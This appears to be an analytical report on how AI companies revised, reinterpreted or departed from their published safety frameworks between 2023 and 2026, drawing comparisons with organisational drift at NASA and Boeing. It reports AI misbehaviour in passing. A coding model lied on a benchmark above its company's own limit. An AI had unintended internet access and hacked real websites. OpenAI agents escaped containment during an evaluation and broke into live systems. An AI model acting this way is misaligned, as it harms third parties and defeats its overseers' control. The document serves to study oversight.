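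The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. A second model with the same ability might add little to the total risk, because anyone who wanted that help could already get it from the first. OpenAI could therefore meet this condition with a model that would have been unacceptable on its own. Anthropic rejected this reasoning in its 2023 footnote. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the competitor, but how much protection that requires depends on the competitor's safeguards.

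Google DeepMind also said, in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some developers adopted them. By April 2025, the companies with the three earliest safety frameworks had all left themselves room to do less if their competitors did less.

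These clauses changed the circumstances in which a company could later lower a safeguard without breaking its own rules, but none of them lowered a safeguard on the day the company published it.

### OpenAI's other changes in April 2025

In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories in the original December 2023 framework, and a high enough score in any of them would have held up a release. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into covert influence operations.

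These measures may well do more to stop election interference than a test score would, because they address how people use the model, and a persuasive model has many harmless uses. But none of them commits OpenAI to holding back a model for being too persuasive, so OpenAI gave up a possible reason to delay a release.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities qualify. The company created separate "Research Categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria. These include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological capabilities, and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI said it would develop tests for them, but they have no thresholds that would require safeguards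 before release.

OpenAI reduced the capability levels for its tracked categories to two. A system with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A system with "Critical" capability could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during its development as well. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

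OpenAI introduced all the changes as a sharper focus with "stronger requirements". That is partly fair, since it also added reports on how it designs its safeguards and checks that they work. The introduction to its short post leaves out the competitor clause and the change to persuasion, but both appear further down. OpenAI did not announce any reduction in the safeguards it was using.

### Anthropic's two small revisions of 2025

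At the end of March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level's tests before it reached the current level. It replaced this with a commitment to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so the old approach would add needless complexity. On its page summarising the revisions, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it had dropped.

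The change mattered in practice because of its timing. In its post about version 3.0, Anthropic says it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Under the 2023 promise, it would have had to finish its ASL-4 tests before training those models. The revision also made the policy stricter in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

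Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly skilled and working for a foreign state. Anthropic changed the footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so the standard no longer covered a highly skilled employee acting alone or a less skilled employee recruited by a foreign government.

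Anthropic called its narrowing of the ASL-3 standard "a minor revision", published a redline and gave its reasons in the changelog. No model had been running under the wider standard, so Anthropic did not withdraw a protection it had already promised for a released model. However, the change made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later the same month.

### What version 3.0 removed

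Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic's reason was that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

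Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead after reviewing a Risk Report. The report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. If the argument relies heavily on the fact that other companies' models pose risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic's stated limit was previously a level of risk that it would not exceed, whatever the benefits. It can now conclude that a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, publish that conclusion and still release the model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risk.

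Anthropic must still delay in two situations, described in an appendix on competitors. If it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when it could adopt them at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay while doing so.

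GovAI describes the change in Anthropic's commitments as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

Before 2026, the strong safeguards were the default unless Anthropic had a reason to invoke the exception. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong or clear evidence about its competitors. This change matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing. Anthropic says in the appendix that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

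### How Anthropic divided its plans from its recommendations

For each of four kinds of dangerous AI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the precautions the company plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
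| Help expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more uses; share the most worrying threats with policymakers | Make the same argument for much better-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND SL4 |
| Sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of later models | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
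| Automate or dramatically speed up important research | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests, better internal attacks on safeguards, externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself, probably with security near RAND SL4 |

RAND, an American research organisation, defines security levels for model weights. SL4 would protect weights from theft by state-level attackers. In version 2.0, Anthropic said it expected to require that kind of security for models that could automate AI research. In version 3.0, that kind of security appears only among the recommendations. RAND considers the next level, SL5, "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

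Anthropic expected to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it did not guarantee this. It did not say it expected to meet them for novel weapons or automated research, where the recommended precautions are hardest to achieve. The gap between what Anthropic planned and what it recommended is therefore widest for the most capable models.

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders. But in version 3.0 of its policy, it recommended that developers who reach the automated research threshold guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. So Anthropic still regarded insiders as a danger, but it placed strong protection against them at a later threshold and did not promise to provide it unilaterally.

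### The new threshold for AI research

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0 has only one threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to GovAI, Anthropic had already interpreted the higher threshold this way.

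In effect, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and its requirement. The company would have had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed AI R&D-4, identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind at the new, higher threshold.

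Anthropic removed the lower threshold when its models were close to crossing it. Two weeks earlier, it had ruled, with some uncertainty, that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. On the same day, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had already committed to writing such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Much of the analysis that the old rule called for could therefore continue, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

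### What Anthropic added in exchange

Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. It must describe the threats, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and any noteworthy departure from practices the company had previously described. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must also explain what it knows about their models and what it has done to encourage regulation.

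This gives outsiders information they did not get from the old promise. An AI system can be dangerous inside a company before its release. GovAI knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But a report does not stop a release, which the old commitment would have done if Anthropic had kept it.

Version 3.0 requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and also leaves out so much that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic or its oversight bodies decide whether a report meets both conditions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete report, and publish their comments, including any disagreements. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require external review, but that it was already running pilots.

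Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says these are not hard commitments, and that it will try to avoid lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached this goal almost three months before its target date, after comparing an automated system with the participants' findings on the biological filters. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but if the result is right, it can now find and repair more weaknesses than before.

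GovAI found that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards with version 3.0, and the company explicitly committed to keeping the ASL-3 protections unilaterally. On this point the new text is firmer than the old one, whose competitor clause applied even to those protections.

### Four more revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. The revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. They also changed the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research in ways that can't be classed simply as tightening or loosening.

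Version 3.2 tightened oversight of the reviewers. Anthropic originally chose them in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April it has needed the Trust's approval to appoint them, and it must also brief the Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The Trust can now request outside reviews, which partly makes up for the narrow conditions in version 3.0.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team make weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise need, by which Anthropic means perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. This is a higher bar, so some models that would have crossed the old threshold may not cross the new one. However, the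 weapon now only needs the potential for harm comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern", but did not say whether it expected models to cross the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold twice. In version 3.1, it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. These can be very different, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, one year would contain two such years of progress, so the improvement would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

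In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI had doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady trend gave less reason to expect. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but under this rule AI could take over a large share of the research without triggering the threshold.

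Under the current text, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused and that looks likely to lead to further acceleration. Because an expected doubling is enough, the company can act before it has measured the change, as it did in November when it declared the threshold met in a filing for investors. In an earlier version of that filing, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Zinner reports.

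The July revision also narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports within the company. Version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog and said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a sensible security precaution, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public report omits something important. The revision also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, which Anthropic said it was already doing.

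### A pause that the policy did not clearly require

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. In the appendix, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Two days later, the company's policy page listed no new version of the policy.

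Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought it was possible to build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wanted companies and governments to slow down enough to manage the risks.

In February, Anthropic withdrew a general promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily paused releases. Its conduct became more cautious, at least for a time, even though its promises had become weaker. A voluntary pause can protect people just as well as a required one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it whenever it judges that its safeguards are ready, without relaxing a published commitment.

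### The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, grades the leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers for the July 2026 edition said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to stop development when a model came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

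Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mainly from public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

The panel included several researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Reviewers with other views might have graded the same policies more generously, but readers can confirm the finding for Anthropic by comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0. The joint finding may also cover changes ranging from a new exception to the removal of the whole commitment, and Axios does not say which applies to which company.

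The index covers much more than pause commitments, so a company can lose marks for relaxing one and still rank above its competitors overall. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, even though the reviewers included it among the companies that had weakened their commitments.

xAI was not among the four, but it fell from fourth place to seventh and failed overall, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can build in safety controls of their own. A company that has never made a firm promise to pause has nothing to relax, so a count of weakened commitments will tend to single out the companies that had promised the most.

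## Departures that companies did not announce

Companies have also departed from their safety frameworks without announcing it. Drift seems likelier in these cases than in announced changes, but a departure counts as drift in the strict sense only if people inside the company moved closer to danger without recognising it. Staff may fully understand a departure that their company has kept from the public.

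### A change missing from OpenAI's list

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that the list of changes left out one relaxation. He said OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Testers do this to estimate the worst case, because someone who stole the weights could do the same. An ordinary chatbot may refuse a question about growing a pathogen, or answer it badly, while a copy trained on biology and trained not to refuse may do much better.

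OpenAI did not mention fine-tuned models in its announcement. Its description of testing sounded like an expansion. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". OpenAI wrote that its improvements "include" the ones it listed, so it did not present the list as complete.

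Frequent automated tests could well catch a sudden jump in ability that an occasional, more laborious test would miss, but they cannot replace testing what a determined attacker could turn the model into. If Adler is right about the requirement, the people who rewrote the framework presumably knew they were dropping it, but readers of the announcement did not. That would be a failure of disclosure rather than drift. It is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI left the change out to avoid criticism or because it seemed too technical for a short post.

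### Three disputes over existing rules

A company can also keep its rules unchanged but interpret them in a way that permits a release. Gallagher describes three disputes of this kind in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, raised the complaints and published the article. The article therefore presents the complainant's side, although Gallagher includes the companies' replies.

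In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating also called for safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

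OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has its own problem, because the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. In April 2025 it listed this ability among its Research Categories, for which it was still developing tests. If a safeguard applies only once a model shows an ability that nobody can reliably measure, it may never apply. OpenAI could have used the safeguards until it had a reliable test. Anthropic once had a similar policy, which required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise.

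The staff who had to apply the rule may really have found it unclear. But page 29 shows that they expected readers to think they had fallen short, so they had noticed the departure. It looks much more like evasion if OpenAI settled on its reading of the rule when the model was ready for release than if staff had always understood the rule that way and had drafted it badly.

Google's dispute concerns its promise to repeat its evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

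The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

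The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, and longer reasoning could account for some of the higher score. But the identity of the model may not matter much for the commitment, because a jump of more than 50 percentage points looks like a material increase in performance whatever produced it. Google may also have kept its promise, since in the passage Gallagher quotes it commits to evaluating the model, and it says it did. Its two answers are slightly awkward together, because a company that believes its old evaluations still apply has less reason to run new ones. Without the results or their dates, an outsider can't tell whether Google broke its rule or followed it without publishing the evidence.

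xAI had set itself a numerical limit, which left less room for interpretation. In August 2025, six months after its deadline under the Seoul commitments, it published a fuller version of its framework. Under this version, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models will say things they don't believe when under pressure. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, with a reported score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

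A coding model may have fewer occasions to lie in the way MASK measures. But Gallagher describes the limit as a condition for deploying any model. Gallagher also argues that a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, may pose a greater risk of loss of control than one that only talks. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Perhaps the limit worked and xAI made the model more honest to meet it, or perhaps xAI did just enough to pass the test.

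Of the three disputes, xAI's looks most like evasion. xAI had published the limit only a week earlier, which is hardly long enough for unnoticed drift, and it had an explanation for why it could exceed the limit, although it might have believed that explanation.

No independent body can settle such disputes before a release. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. However, a company has some choice over which document to submit. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it includes levels of risk but no binding safeguards. If so, Anthropic could break one of its more detailed voluntary promises without breaking the law.

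Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat a model that seemed dangerous as if it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically hadn't. He believes Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about which models to release. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because they are likely to rationalise when rushing to release a model.

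### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy during the first year. It found four shortfalls.

| What fell short | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| A round of evaluations finished three days late | Lengthened the interval from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | Rewrote the policy to remove an ambiguity about whether they had to |
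| Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Changed the policy to reflect that its methods could not measure such a buffer with confidence |

Anthropic justified the longer interval by saying that the three extra days had let its teams get better performance out of the model and so evaluate it better. It also thought its replacement autonomy tasks were a stronger test than the originals, which it had always regarded as placeholders.

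The techniques missing from the tests in the third row can make a large difference. They included asking a model to reason step by step, and letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A test that allowed only one attempt would greatly understate what this model could do for a user who kept trying and could recognise a correct answer. Anthropic had recorded these limitations in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

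Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. It changed the rule in three cases and set out to improve its practice in the fourth.

This looks more like drift than any of the disputed readings do. A three-day delay broke the rule but nothing bad happened, and it led to a new rule with an interval three months longer. Alaska Airlines also lengthened its lubrication intervals through official changes that seemed sensible at the time.

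But Anthropic still described each shortfall as a shortfall, whereas NASA's engineers had come to regard O-ring erosion as normal. Its argument for more time, that careful testing is slow, also doesn't depend on the late tests having found nothing alarming. On this evidence, the change was an ordinary correction to a rule that had proved impractical. It could still become a step towards drift if staff later treated six months as the starting point for the next extension and forgot why Anthropic had once chosen three.

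### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic did not know about its most serious departure while it was happening. The company first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where it pays people to talk to its models and judge the answers so that it can improve the models.

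The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports details from Anthropic's August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, but Anthropic said many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. It admitted in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

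A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached anyone who might have reviewed them. Rasmussen warned that a control system can be no better than its measurements, and here the logs would have shown that the filters were off.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, planned red-teaming accounted for most of the others, and 62 came from neither source. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful uses.

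Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, but the search could have missed an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job. Such a person would have had a good excuse for asking dangerous questions, and staff read only a small sample of the conversations from those exercises.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, without considering the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

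This error was less noticed than the drift Rasmussen and Vaughan describe, in which people know what they are doing but misjudge how dangerous it is. Anthropic did not know the filters were off, and its staff had not gradually stopped using them on these platforms, because the filters had never run there. The danger could still have grown over the eleven months, even though nobody changed the setting, if contractors were working with successively more capable models.

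Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used models for purposes outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors acted deliberately, but the flaw they exploited was another error that Anthropic had not noticed.

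Mowshowitz was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how much usage they affect. He cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### Cases that outsiders never hear about

Most of these cases became known because the company involved published information about them. OpenAI acknowledged the doubt about its safeguards in its safety report, and xAI reported a score above its own limit. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in August, about four months after the gap ended. Companies that publish less give critics less to find, so the known cases are a poor guide to which companies depart from their commitments most often.

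Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web noted that no competitor had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Other companies may have had no such failures, or they may have missed them or decided not to disclose them.

Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report, assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Outside readers can do little to check that assumption. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the report.

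METR did review one section of Anthropic's Risk Report, on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's report can do little to discover an incident the company left out. METR's reviewers expected different terms for future reviews.

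Anthropic gave one of its own models, an instance of Mythos 5, much wider access. The model searched internal messages, documents and code for anything that the draft of the misalignment section had omitted or misrepresented. It wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the model considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this review alerted readers to an incident they could not otherwise have known about.

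Employees can also reveal departures. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help if a colleague adopts a convenient reading of a rule or skips a test. It would have helped less with the missing filters, because staff would first have had to notice that the filters were off.

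## The view that announced relaxation is a form of drift

Someone who thinks AI companies are drifting can point to public decisions as evidence. NASA's managers signed and filed their waivers, and Vaughan writes that flying with increasingly serious damage became routine and "officially condoned". If NASA could drift through official decisions, an AI company might drift through published ones.

On this view, an announced relaxation is still drift if the people making it don't see it as a loss of safety, or if nobody considers it together with earlier relaxations. Either can be true of a relaxation that is recorded in a changelog.

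### How following the rules can reassure people

NASA's engineers were anxious because they knew that the boosters worked but not why they worked as they did. NASA's procedures recorded the decisions to keep flying, and according to Vaughan, following those procedures also helped convince the engineers that their risk assessments were correct. People still had to decide which problems deserved their time. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he spent far more of each day on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

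An AI company's revision procedure could have the same effect. At Anthropic, the executives who propose a change, the board members who approve it and the staff who write the changelog entry could all confirm that they had done their part even if no one had asked how much protection the policy had lost since 2023.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a more recent example of official steps that together caused harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first meant it to act only in rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upward, but later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. For each change, Boeing produced an assessment finding it acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly,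 and both crashed.

### Four mechanisms that may be at work in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues compare the 737 MAX and *Challenger* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They identify four mechanisms behind drift and argue that all four now operate in AI companies. They also think AI companies are more exposed to drift than NASA or Boeing, because the companies are young and have no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry currently does becomes the standard.

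**Production pressure** gives people a reason to treat safety work as an obstacle, because a safety test can delay a release and a bad result can block it. Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a handful of companies and rivalry between the United States and China as sources of this pressure. They argue that people who want to slow down now have to prove their case, as engineers had to on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

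The pressure is real, but their evidence that the burden of proof has shifted is thin. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before any AI company had a safety framework, so those works can't show how companies make release decisions today. Anthropic's own policies are better evidence. Version 2.2 required caution when the evidence about a model was unclear, whereas version 3.0 lets the company carry on when the evidence about its competitors is unclear.

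**False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that when a company releases a model without incident, people gain confidence in both the model and the tests it passed, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another organisation's live systems.

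That incident is good evidence that a company can overestimate its containment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had relaxed its containment because earlier tests had gone well. False assurance also explains little about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote in its post about that version that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risks were low. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. NASA's engineers took ambiguous evidence as permission to keep flying, whereas Anthropic says that in such cases it put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution.

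Structural secrecy, which hid the seriousness of the O-ring problem at NASA, may also affect AI companies. Barkett and colleagues note that safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. They point to researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety.

These departures don't fit structural secrecy well, because a researcher who warns the leadership, loses the argument and resigns has still given the leadership the information. The three former employees whom Barkett and colleagues name (Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders) also all worked at OpenAI, and the paper cites accounts they gave in 2024, before OpenAI relaxed its framework in April 2025. Anthropic's missing biological filters are a clearer case of structural secrecy, because the people who wrote its first Risk Report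 didn't know the filters were off.

**Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when a regulator comes to rely on the organisation it is meant to check. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis for the American aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same problem in AI companies that write their own frameworks, run their own tests and decide whether they have passed. They add that the expertise needed to judge advanced models builds up inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

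Self-assessment is a weakness, but "erosion" implies that outside oversight of AI companies used to be stronger, and in 2023 there was almost none. Since then, California has required large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them, and Anthropic has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Oversight may still be falling behind the technology. That would be dangerous too, but it would differ from what happened at Boeing, where decades of successful collaboration had made the regulator too trusting.

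Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the companies' revisions would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift can work but not how often organisations under similar pressure end in disaster.

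### How small losses add up

Suppose a company starts with a margin between its stated limit and the safety boundary, and each revision gives up 10 per cent of the remaining margin. After *n* revisions, the company has 0.9ⁿ of its original margin.

| Revision | Margin left | Loss compared with the version before | Loss compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 19% |
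| 3 | 73% | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% | 41% |
| 8 | 43% | 10% | 57% |

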